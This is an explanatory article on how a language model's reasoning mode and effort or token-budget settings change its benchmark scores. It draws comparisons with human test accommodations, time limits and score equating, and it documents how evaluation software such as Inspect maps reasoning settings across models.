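# Reasoning mode as a measurement condition in AI benchmark reporting

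## Three ways a model can be made to answer a test question

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers of large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, announce these scores when they release a model. The score often changes with the model's reasoning mode, which is the way it reaches an answer. A model can answer at once, write out its working first because the prompt asks for it, or go through a reasoning phase that its developer trained it to produce. Readers nevertheless tend to treat a score as a fact about the model alone.

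### One sum, three outputs

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

The researchers gave the model a question about apples, preceded by a solved example about tennis balls that showed only the answer. The model followed the pattern and gave 27, which is wrong. This is a direct answer, in which the model writes no intermediate steps. The researchers then changed only the example, so that it showed its working (5 balls, plus 2 cans of 3, makes 11). This time the model wrote that 23 apples less 20 leaves 3, and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, which is the right answer. This is a prompted chain of thought, which can also be produced without an example. Kojima, Gu and colleagues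 (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got the same behaviour by adding the words "Let's think step by step" after the question. They called the model twice, first to get the working and then, with the working pasted in, to get a bare number that a program can mark.

With trained reasoning, the user can type in only the apple question. The model works inside a marked block, then gives its answer. For this sum the block might hold the same two steps, perhaps followed by a check that 9 is plausible. On harder questions it can run to many pages, with false starts and corrections. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes the usual layout as the reasoning process, then a final solution, then the final answer, so working can appear both in the block and in the solution that the user reads. The reasoning comes from the training. The machine-learning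 author Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls the markers cosmetic, since they serve to let software separate the reasoning from the answer and hide the reasoning if need be.

### Why written steps help

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The Qwen3 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, pick each token from a vocabulary of 151,669, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). To choose one token, the model passes everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and uses the same 36 whether the question is easy or hard. A longer question adds tokens to process side by side, but it doesn't add layers.

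A model that answers the apple question directly therefore has a few passes through the stack to subtract, add and state the result. If it first writes forty tokens of working, it has forty more passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains this in terms of serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The network's depth limits how many such steps the model can perform without writing them down, but writing T steps can raise that number to T.

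The written tokens also store results. The next step of the apple sum needs the "3", and once it is written the model can read it back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each intermediate token to a recurrent state, a memory that a program updates as it runs.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that writing out the working helps transformers, the network design behind most current language models, evaluate expressions made of numbers, brackets and the four operations. Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a width that grows as any polynomial in the length of the expression. Assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe, there is some length at which no such transformer can directly give the right answer to every expression. But a transformer with five layers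 and a fixed width can handle any length if it writes out the working one operation at a time. Each token fed back in as input adds another pass through the layers, which increases what the paper calls effective depth.

It matters what the tokens contain. Wei and colleagues had a model write only a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the needed equation. It did about as well as with no steps at all, and the same was true when the working came after the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing working that a model had already written. On two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME, open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers erased the chain before the model gave its answer. Shuffling the chain's sentences did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens did as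 much harm as erasing it. This fits the idea that the chain stores results, since shuffling the sentences leaves those results intact while shuffling the tokens mostly destroys them. That idea may not be the full explanation, because the paper also cites earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens reproduced some of the gains.

These results may apply only partly to an ordinary benchmark. The proofs concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show that a large model *had* to get the apples wrong, since that problem takes only two operations on small numbers. Some calculations need no written steps at any length, or very few layers. Li and colleagues point out that a single layer is enough in practice to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. He and colleagues measured the losses from erasing the chain of a model that has learned to rely on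 one. This is harsher than testing a model in a mode meant for direct answers, so those losses are not estimates of the gap between two modes. The theory gives a reason to expect that gap to be large on long chains of dependent steps and small on questions that need one step or none, but its size on a given benchmark has to be measured by experiment.

### From a prompt to a setting

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues published the version that uses worked examples and Kojima and colleagues published the version that uses a single sentence. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs) to produce and refine a chain of thought without being prompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would see a summary of that chain, not the raw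 text. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, and its Chinese developer published the training method. According to Raschka, the training rewarded correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems and use of the expected format, but did not score the content of the reasoning. R1 had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off. Hybrid models, which can run with trained reasoning on or off, came in 2025. In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced what the company called the first hybrid model on the market, and Qwen3 brought the same choice to open models that spring. By 2026 the usual control had become a menu of effort levels. Raschka counts five or six levels for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and finds some version of the menu in almost every leading model.

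Effort settings and thinking budgets are easy to confuse, because both make the reasoning longer or shorter. An effort setting is a named level, such as low or high, that controls how much the model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any level. A thinking budget is a limit in tokens. In Qwen3, when the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must give its solution now. The model then answers from whatever it has worked out. A model with a budget of 10,000 tokens may still stop after fifty on the apple sum, so neither setting can be used to measure how much reasoning took place. That requires a count of the reasoning tokens, which are the tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. According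 to *Reasoning models*, a page in the same documentation, developers who use OpenAI's models through the company's interface pay for these tokens but cannot see them.

A hybrid model can still reason in its reply when its reasoning mode is switched off. To switch off Qwen3's reasoning, the software places an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, but nothing prevents the model from reasoning after that block. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on AIME problems in both modes and found an average output of 11,394 tokens with reasoning on and 4,062 with it off. In one of the "off" replies, the model left the block empty and then wrote "wait" in the middle of its solution, as it might have done inside the block. An average of 4,062 tokens is plainly too long for direct answers, so replies labeled "reasoning off" may be much closer to a chain of thought.

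### What "model A scores 80%" leaves out

In human testing, the *construct* is the ability a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Testers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from answers. The *administration conditions* are everything the tester fixes about how the test runs, including time, tools, instructions, and the form the answer must take. For a language model, they also include the reasoning mode and the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that o1's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

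Suppose the tester holds the other conditions constant. A score is then a function of four things, the model M, the question set Q, the mode m and the budget b:

S(M, Q, m, b) = the average, over all questions q in Q, of the probability that M answers q correctly in mode m with budget b.

This only extends the notation of *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025), in which the chance of each possible answer depends on the question and the mode. Some researchers would merge the last two terms. *HRBench* (2026), for example, defines a thinking mode as one control parameter that is either a two-way switch or a number of tokens between zero and some maximum. It seems better to keep the terms separate, because a chain of thought elicited by a prompt can be the same length as one instilled by training but differ in other ways. If a model offers effort levels instead of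 a budget, the level replaces b. Not every combination exists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns an error when a developer sets its effort to "none", so that model has no reasoning-off score to report.

"Model A scores 80% on benchmark Q" fixes M and Q. It leaves m and b open. That might be harmless if the sentence stood alone, but people publish scores in order to compare them. Take some invented numbers. Model A scores 80% with trained reasoning and model B scores 75% with direct answers, and a table lists A first, five points ahead. Suppose A gets 60% when it answers directly. The lead of five points then consists of two parts:

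80 − 75 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 75) = 20 − 15.

The 20 is what reasoning adds to A's score, and the −15 is the difference between the models when both answer directly, which favours B. If B gets 78% with trained reasoning, then A leads by two points when both models reason and trails by fifteen when neither does. The difference between A and B therefore depends on how each model is made to answer, and a reader could not have worked out any of this from the original table.

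### Two questions for the evidence

The effect of the mode on scores is the size of S(M, Q, m₁, b₁) − S(M, Q, m₂, b₂), with the model and the questions held fixed. An experiment can measure this difference by running the model both ways, often enough to average out the randomness in its answers, and subtracting the scores. This requires an answer key but no judgment about what the benchmark measures.

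It is harder to find out whether the mode changes what the scores measure, because the construct cannot be observed directly and a model can reach a correct answer in different ways. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization, comprehension and reasoning. They define comprehension as learned associations that survive rewording, and reasoning as a search through intermediate steps. One of their examples asks for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has met the term "appeal to ignorance" can simply retrieve it. Even a sum may need little reasoning from a model trained on ten thousand like it. They argue that accuracy does not show which of these processes produced the answer.

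In a hypothetical test of 50 recall questions and 50 long sums, a model answering directly gets 30 recall questions and 20 sums right, a score of 50%. With reasoning on, it scores 70%. If it now gets 40 recall questions and 30 sums right, the gain is spread evenly over the test, which would at least fit the idea of one ability tested under easier conditions. If it gets 30 recall questions and 40 sums right, recall has not changed, and the score depends much more on skill at long calculations than it did before. The gain is 20 points either way. That is enough for a company that will only run the model with reasoning on and wants to know how many questions it will get right, but it doesn't show which case occurred. An unchanged score would be no more informative, because a model that went from 30 recall questions and 20 sums to 20 recall questions and 30 sums would still score 50%, with a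 different set of correct answers.

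## What human testing says about changed conditions

People who test students have long had to decide whether a score earned under changed conditions means the same as everyone else's. A student with poor eyesight may ask to have the questions read aloud, for example, or a student with a reading disability may ask for twice the usual time. Testing specialists have developed a vocabulary for that decision and have run experiments on many thousands of students. Much, but not all, of this work applies to a model that can answer with or without reasoning.

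Testers fix the conditions of a test so that a difference in scores has one likely cause. If one student has an hour and another has two, the second student's extra marks may come from greater knowledge or from the extra hour. However, the measurement specialist Michael Kane, in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), points out that fixed conditions remove random variation but add systematic error, because the same condition can hold some people back more than others. A one-hour limit, for example, lowers a slow reader's score more than a fast reader's. Similarly, if every model were run in direct-answer mode, a model trained to reason first might lose far more marks than one trained to answer at once.

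### Accommodation and modification

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. In *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, its briefing slides on the 2014 edition, AERA distinguishes two kinds of change to a test. An accommodation keeps the original construct, and the scores are comparable with those from the unchanged test. A modification changes the construct, and the scores may not be comparable.

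NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) describes a high-school student with a serious visual impairment who takes a history exam with a school-provided helper reading the questions aloud. In *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) distinguish target skills, which a test exists to measure, from access skills, which people need in order to show their target skills. For this student, knowledge of history is the target skill and eyesight is an access skill. If the exam tested reading instead, the helper would be performing the target skill for the student.

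A calculator can be an accommodation or a modification, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose an arithmetic test asks for 47 × 68. A student with a calculator can get 3,196 without knowing how to multiply, so the score no longer depends on that skill and the calculator is a modification. If a physics test asks how far a stone falls in three seconds, the student still has to know that the distance is half of 9.8 times the square of the time, which gives 44.1 metres. The calculator only prevents a slip in working out 4.9 × 9 from lowering the score of a student who knows the physics, so it is an accommodation, provided that it has no formulas stored in it. An examiner who thinks that physicists should do such sums by hand would disagree, because that examiner's construct includes arithmetic.

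Testers have often called a change to the testing occasion an accommodation and a change to the test itself a modification. Kettler and Dembitzer, in *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments*, question this rule and propose looking at evidence of reliability and validity instead. The calculator example supports their case, because a calculator leaves the printed questions unchanged in both tests but invalidates only the arithmetic test as a measure of its construct.

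A reasoning mode also leaves the questions unchanged. Written steps resemble scratch paper more than a calculator, because the model still does the work itself. Letting the model run code would be closer to a calculator. Scratch paper would invalidate a test of mental arithmetic but not a test of multiplication. So trained reasoning may be an accommodation or a modification, depending on whether the ability being tested includes reaching the answer without writing anything down, which a benchmark description such as "mathematical reasoning" doesn't specify.

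Suppose a history question asks how many years passed between the Battle of Hastings and Magna Carta. The target skill is knowing the dates, 1066 and 1215, and subtraction is an access skill. A model that writes down both dates before subtracting is less likely to get the answer wrong through bad arithmetic, so its score is arguably a better measure of its historical knowledge. But if the researcher wants to know how much a model can work out inside its layers before it writes a word, writing down the dates first defeats the purpose.

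### When speed is part of the construct

The nearest human counterpart to a limit on reasoning is a time limit. Specialists call a test speeded to the extent that its scores depend on speed as well as correctness. In a pure speed test, such as a test of clerical checking, everyone can do every item, and the score reflects how many they finish. In a power test, the items get harder, and the score reflects how hard a problem a person can solve. Kane, in Margolis and Feinberg, treats speed and power tests as two ends of a continuum. Most educational tests lie near the power end, but speed usually still matters somewhat. For example, Kane notes that a student who needs two hours to solve a quadratic equation may not be using algebra.

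Kane adds a category for work that is urgent by nature, such as landing a plane or objecting in court. This work has to be fast enough for its purpose, but going faster than that isn't necessarily better. A realistic time limit is part of the construct in tests of such work, but it is a potential source of error in an ordinary power test. The 2014 *Standards* ask developers to study how far scores include a speed component and whether that component suits the test's purpose.

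Speed may be part of what a test is meant to measure more often than test users assume. Benjamin Lovett, in his chapter of Margolis and Feinberg, describes a survey of 290 teachers at schools of osteopathic medicine, over 93% of whom considered it critical that doctors can recall and apply knowledge without hesitation. He also describes an experiment by Woods and colleagues, who taught undergraduates about invented diseases. Some students learned only the symptoms, while others also learned how each disease caused them. When the students then diagnosed new cases, those who understood the causes did better under time pressure but not with unlimited time. Similarly, two models that get nearly everything right after long reasoning may still differ sharply when they have to answer directly, without writing down any steps.

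A company that wants a model to answer telephone callers within a second or two is in the position of Kane's pilot, and short reasoning is part of what it needs to test. A company that claims its model can solve competition mathematics is running something closer to a power test. A tight limit then causes what Kane calls a time-limit error, the gap between the score under the limit and the score without it. For a model M on questions Q in mode m, the corresponding gap is

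S(M, Q, m, b) − S(M, Q, m, b_max),

where b is the budget in the test and b_max is one large enough that raising it further makes no difference.

Kane considers the average of this error for a whole population, a group and a single person. If a time limit lowers everyone's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but too many people will fall below a fixed pass mark. If it lowers one group's scores more than another's, it biases the comparison between them. Unequal effects are more likely with reasoning modes. The invented models A and B gained 20 and 3 points when they reasoned, so no single correction would turn both models' direct-answer scores into reasoning scores.

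Repeating the test doesn't remove this kind of error. A 20-point gap between two modes stays at 20 points however many runs are averaged, whereas a random error of 3 points falls to 1 when averaged over nine independent runs of a model. Independent random errors also combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a small one adds little to a larger one. In one of Kane's examples, adding an error of 1 point to an error of 3 gives √(9 + 1) = 3.16, an increase of about 5%.

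### What extra time does

Testers once judged speededness by counting how many people finished. A guideline from the 1950s treated a test as unspeeded if virtually everyone reached three-quarters of the items and at least 80% answered the last one. Brent Bridgeman, in Margolis and Feinberg, explains that this no longer works because students now skip hard questions, come back to them if they can, and guess when time is running out. A badly rushed test can therefore look complete.

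He prefers experiments that assign students to conditions at random. In 2000 and 2001 he and his colleagues used an unscored section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, that looked like the others. Every student had 30 minutes, but some had fewer questions, which gave them up to 50 percent more time per question. More than 8,000 students took each version. On the SAT's scale of 200 to 800, extra time raised verbal scores by less than 7 points. On one set of mathematics questions, it raised the scores of moderately high scorers by about 30 points, and by about 20 when the researchers repeated the study. The weakest students gained almost nothing or lost points. The SAT penalized wrong answers at the time, and with more time per question these students attempted hard questions and chose tempting wrong options.

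Extra time also helped on questions far from the end. The share of students who answered correctly rose from 51% to 61% on a mathematics question that was twelfth of the 17 the researchers compared. A time limit evidently changes how people work through the whole test. An effort setting could affect a model similarly, since it can alter the reasoning on every question. But if a thinking budget simply cuts the model off, and the model has no information about it, the budget can change only the replies that reach the limit. Counting those replies is therefore quite a good guide to where such a budget had an effect, although the same kind of count is a poor guide for students.

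These experiments measure what extra time does for students in general. Testers who grant it to particular students need to know whether it mainly helps the people who need it. They check this with the *differential boost* test, which compares two gains:

boost difference = (gain of students with a disability) − (gain of students without one).

A positive difference suggests that the extra time removes an obstacle specific to the disability. A stricter version, called the interaction hypothesis, also requires that students without a disability gain nothing. If they gain too, the time limit was lowering scores in both groups, and extending it for only one group is harder to justify.

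Lovett cites three systematic reviews that go against the strict version, all of which found that extra time raises the scores of students with and without disabilities. Which group gains more can change with the original time limit, even when the students are the same. When the limit is moderately tight, some students without disabilities finish early, so students with disabilities can gain more from extra time. When it is very tight, nearly everyone works until the end, and students without disabilities may gain more because they get more done in each extra minute. When it is loose enough, hardly anyone gains.

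Students who took admissions tests with extra time have later done worse than students who got similar scores in standard time. Lovett describes a study by Searcy and colleagues of medical students who had taken the admissions test for American medical schools, 76,262 of them in standard time and 449 with extra time. The two groups had almost identical average scores, but 17.9% of the extended-time group failed the first stage of the medical licensing exam at their first attempt, against 6% of the standard-time group, and 32.8% against 13.9% failed to graduate within four years. Law school admissions data show the same pattern in first-year grades. These differences can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because nearly everyone who had it also had a disability, and the studies generally didn't record whether those students received extra time again in their later exams.

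Both methods could be applied to models. Reasoning raises A's score by 20 points from 60% and B's by 3 points from 75%, so the boost difference is 17 points. The human version of this calculation is informative because an independent diagnosis identifies who needs the changed condition, but no such diagnosis identifies A as the model that needs to reason. B also has less room to improve. Testing prediction may be more useful. A researcher could take pairs of models with equal scores, one reasoning and one answering directly, and see whether they do equally well on later work.

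### Thinking aloud and explaining

Prompted chain of thought has a closer counterpart in psychology than in exams. Psychologists who study problem solving often ask people to talk while they work, so they need to know whether talking affects how well people do. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that the effect depends on what people are asked to say. They expected people who only voice the thoughts they are already having to perform as they would in silence. Having to explain those thoughts should change people's thinking, because it requires information they would not otherwise have attended to.

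Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the proposal with a meta-analysis that combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. Performance improved when the instructions asked people to describe or explain their thoughts. Both kinds of request tended to slow people down, but thinking aloud brought no improvement, so extra time alone probably doesn't account for the benefit of explaining.

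The average effect is zero, but some groups and tasks differ. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) discusses a study in which older adults gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, by thinking aloud. Younger adults gained nothing, and three other tasks showed no effect at either age. Other researchers have found that talking makes people worse at recognizing faces and at solving problems that require sudden insight. The wording of a request can also matter. Double and Birney describe experiments in which rating one's confidence after each question affected reasoning scores, and the effect weakened when the researchers replaced "confident" with "likely".

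Prompted chain of thought resembles the request to explain, because it makes the model produce material that it would not otherwise have produced and that then feeds into the answer. The worked examples that Wei and colleagues used even show the model what an explanation should look like. Thinking aloud is different because the person already has the thoughts and only adds the speech. A model that answers the cafeteria sum directly has not written an intermediate "3" that it could read out. The improvement probably also has different causes in people and models, since explaining changes what a person pays attention to, whereas written steps give a model more passes through its layers and a place to store results. The size of the effect in people therefore doesn't indicate its size in models.

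Thinking aloud is roughly comparable to showing a model's trained reasoning instead of hiding it. A model like o1 produces its chain of thought whether or not users can read it, so hiding the chain should not change the score. Such a model already works step by step, so prompting it to do so is less likely to improve its score than prompting a model that would otherwise answer immediately.

### Converting one score into another

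A tester may want to convert scores from one test into scores on another, or scores from one condition into scores under another condition of the same test. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, uses "equating" for alternate forms of a single test and "linking" for distinct tests. Testing specialists commonly distinguish four methods, which have different requirements for the tests and their conditions.

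*Equating* has the strictest requirements. It applies to forms that testers build to one specification, such as the March and June versions of an exam. The forms must measure the same construct equally precisely under the same conditions, so that it makes no difference to students which one they take. *Calibration* also requires a single construct, but the tests may differ in difficulty or precision, as a 20-question quiz and a 100-question exam do. Conditions may differ only in ways that don't change the construct.

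*Concordance* pairs scores from tests such as the SAT and ACT, which measure similar but distinct constructs. It matches scores that have the same rank in a particular population. The two tests can have different conditions, but each test's conditions must stay as they were when the tester collected the data. *Projection* predicts one score from another. The constructs need not be similar, but some people must have taken both tests. The prediction holds only for people and conditions like those in the data.

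Scores from two reasoning modes don't qualify for equating, since the conditions differ by design. Calibration would require evidence that both modes measure the same ability, which is the point in doubt. That leaves concordance and projection. Suppose that a group of models averages 50% with direct answers and 70% with reasoning, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 10 and 8 points, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. One model scores 60% directly, one standard deviation above average. A simple linear concordance pairs this with the reasoning score one standard deviation above average:

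70 + 8 = 78.

Projection allows for the imperfect correlation and predicts a score closer to the average:

70 + 0.6 × 8 = 74.8.

The two methods also give different results when converting reasoning scores to direct scores. Concordance converts a reasoning score of 78% back to 60%, whereas projection predicts a direct score of 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 56%. A tester who used a concordance table to forecast individual scores would therefore tend to overestimate strong models and underestimate weak ones. Both methods' results would change with a different group of models.

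A converted score is a poor substitute for running the model in the other mode, which is easy with a hybrid model and easier than retesting people. When the same people take two tests, practice and fatigue can favour one of the tests, so testers can have half of the people take them in the opposite order, which Moses calls a counterbalanced design. A model that starts each run afresh doesn't need this precaution. Conversion is mainly of interest when the other mode is unavailable, as with GPT-6 Astra, which has no reasoning-off setting.

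### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists also distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they know they are being tested and try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they do from day to day. Exams are meant to measure maximum performance and personality questionnaires typical performance, but an exam can fail to measure the maximum if the result doesn't matter to the people taking it. Bridgeman, in Margolis and Feinberg, describes a study of a school achievement test that compared about 150 classrooms under a time limit with 360,000 students who had none. The differences were all smaller than one point, but from grade 7 upwards the students with a time limit did slightly better. Bridgeman speculates that the pressure may have made older students try harder.

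With a model, the tester chooses the effort level. The highest setting, perhaps with many attempts at each question, comes closer to maximum performance, and the default setting comes closer to what most users will see. OpenAI's three AIME scores for o1, which rose with the number of attempts, fall at different points between the two. Ability and fatigue limit what a person can do, but a tester can keep buying attempts and tokens for a model until the money runs out. A "maximum" score for a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the budget is also reported. Whether a published score should be a maximum or a typical one depends on the claim it supports.

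### Where a model differs from a test taker

In human testing, an accommodation is a departure from a standard condition. A condition counts as standard partly because a norm group took the test that way. A norm group is a sample of people whose results are used to interpret later scores. Models have no norm group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from a handful of originals, and that researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample would be. They add that models change so fast that it may be impossible to define a population. Without a norm group, it is arbitrary to call direct answers the standard condition and reasoning the exception, or the reverse.

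The second difference is that a developer trained the model to reason by rewarding correct answers, possibly to problems much like those on the test. When a tester switches on a hybrid model's reasoning, the gain may therefore reflect that additional training as well as the additional tokens. If the two modes belong to separate models, the comparison mixes the effect of the mode with every other difference between the models. A student given extra time uses skills she already has, so her gain has no equivalent complication, except perhaps when she has been coached in how to use the time.

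A thinking budget also differs from a time limit because the same 10,000 tokens take longer on slow hardware than on fast. Students divide one time allowance among all the questions, so they can use a minute saved on an easy question for a hard one. Bridgeman reports that when the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, gave scores to anyone who answered 80% of the questions, well-coached students could deliberately stop at 80% and have 129 seconds for each question instead of 103. A benchmark usually puts each question to the model separately with a fresh budget, so the model can't use tokens saved on one question for the next. Much of a time limit's effect on people comes from pacing, which for a model tested this way only involves how it spends tokens within a single question.

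### The objection to human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to AI systems at all. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the questions in a human test, and the rules for interpreting its scores, by studying how a particular population answers. A language model doesn't belong to that population. The trait a test measures may not apply to a model either, because psychologists derived it from human behaviour.

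Their example of personality questionnaires shows how a model can get a human-looking score by giving every statement the same answer. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses some of them. If a model answers 4 to everything, each reversed statement counts as 2, and with equal numbers of both kinds it averages 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have an ordinary personality.

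Sühr and colleagues extend the criticism to benchmarks that claim to measure intelligence. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions could raise a model's average considerably, but few people would say it made the model more intelligent.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a model has a human trait because it did well on a human test, but a much weaker one to borrowing the rules for administering tests. Testers can report the time limit, or decline to compare scores across conditions without evidence, without assuming anything about the test taker's mind. Engineers follow similar rules when they report a car's fuel consumption separately for city and motorway driving. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the 2014 *Standards* could be a blueprint for testing AI, and they acknowledge that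 some software already standardizes how researchers administer benchmarks.

A tester can't call a reasoning mode an accommodation without first knowing the construct, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that a benchmark measures the same thing even from one model to the next. Researchers can use statistical models to test whether it does, a property called measurement invariance. Until someone has done so for a given benchmark, calling a mode an "accommodation" or a "modification" is a hypothesis.

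Kane explains that to measure how much a time limit lowers one person's score, a tester would need that person to take the test with and without the limit, preferably several times and in several versions, which is almost never feasible. Sühr and colleagues point out that with a model, however, researchers can change a single condition and observe the effect directly.

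## What a reasoning setting actually controls

Using the notation S(M, Q, m, b) requires knowing the mode m and the budget b, but testers know only which settings they requested. The request passes through evaluation software and the developer's servers before it reaches the model, and either can alter it, so the model may reason more or less than the tester intended.

### One label, several conditions

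The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes Inspect, a program that puts benchmark questions to models and records their answers. Inspect works with models from many companies and has a single effort option with seven values: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Most companies accept only some of these, so Inspect translates the tester's choice into something the model will take. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a page of Inspect's documentation, lists the translations, along with the level each model uses if the tester sets nothing. Here are six of them:

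| Model | Tester sets "none" | Tester sets "high" | Tester sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | reasoning off | reasoning on, at the only level there is | reasoning off |
| GPT-5.6 | reasoning off | high effort | medium effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reasoning stays on | high effort | medium effort |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not listed | budget of 16,000 tokens | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | reasoning off | high effort, the same as for "medium" | high effort |
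| GLM-5.3, hosted by Fireworks | Inspect sends "none" unchanged | high effort | max effort |

A tester who uses Inspect to request no reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5 still gets medium-effort reasoning, because Inspect leaves the thinking field out of the request and the model uses its default. The same request to Claude Fable 5.1 produces high-effort reasoning, which is that model's default. Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't think before it starts, but it writes short notes between tool calls, and Inspect receives those notes as reasoning. GPT-6 Astra returns an error, so the tester learns that the condition isn't available.

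The developer defined "high" for some models, but for others Inspect's programmers chose a number of tokens. Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5 (apart from a few details) and Google's Gemini 2.5 take token budgets, so Inspect converts "low" to 4,096 tokens, "medium" to 10,000 and "high" to 16,000. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, used 1,024, 8,192 and 24,576 for the same three levels. Inspect's "low" is four times *ReasonLab*'s, and its "high" is about two-thirds of *ReasonLab*'s. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, calculates the budget for models that need one as a share of the output limit. The share for "high" is 0.8, so "high" means 8,000 reasoning tokens when the output limit is 10,000 and 80,000 when it is 100,000.

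Different reasoning labels can produce the same condition. Every level from minimal to max has the same effect on Mistral's models. On Gemini 3 and later models, high, xhigh and max are equivalent. DeepSeek's own servers currently run V4 Pro's "low" requests at high effort, so a chart of that model's score at low, medium and high would show three measurements of one condition, and any differences between them would be noise. The effect of a label can also depend on the host. Inspect sends "medium" to DeepSeek as "high", but sends it unchanged to Together, another company that serves the same model.

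Default reasoning settings range from none on Mistral Medium 3.5 to max on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so testers who leave the setting alone may compare a model that isn't reasoning with one at full effort. Defaults also change between versions. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that a request without an effort level runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, so running the same script on both without setting the level would change the effort as well as the model.

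Even the default can be hard to determine. Inspect's table lists "medium" for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none". For GPT-5.1, the table also lists "medium", while Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* reference page lists "none". The developer's own page is probably the better guide to its model, but a tester who sets the level explicitly doesn't have to choose between sources.

Explicitly setting two models to the same level still doesn't equalize how much they reason. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "high" produces a different amount of thinking on each. The setting may do nothing for an open model run on the tester's own computer, because many such models have no effort levels and their reasoning is turned on or off by a separate switch in the prompt template.

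### Instructions, ceilings and quotas

A reasoning setting can be an instruction, which tells the model how much to reason but leaves the exact amount to the model, or a ceiling, which stops the model after a certain number of tokens. No setting in Inspect's documentation is a quota that makes the model use an exact number of tokens, although "high effort" and "16,000 tokens" are easy to misread that way.

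Effort levels are instructions to the model, and Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at xhigh and max. GPT-5.6, by contrast, may use no reasoning tokens on questions it judges easy, even at higher levels, according to UK AISI.

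A high-effort score for such a model can mix two modes. If the model reasons on a share p of the questions, then

score = p × (accuracy where it reasoned) + (1 − p) × (accuracy where it did not).

Suppose a model at high effort reasons on 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of them right, and answers the other 60 directly and gets 57 right. Its score is 87%. Because the model reasoned on the questions it treated as hard, its lower accuracy on them (75% against 95%) doesn't show that reasoning hurt. To measure the effect of reasoning, a tester would have to run the same questions with and without it.

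The wording of the prompt can also affect how much a model reasons. Anthropic tells developers that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages Claude to think, while "Answer directly without deliberating." suppresses thinking. Two testers who use the same model at the same effort level can therefore get different amounts of reasoning if one of them includes such a sentence, which that tester may consider part of the question.

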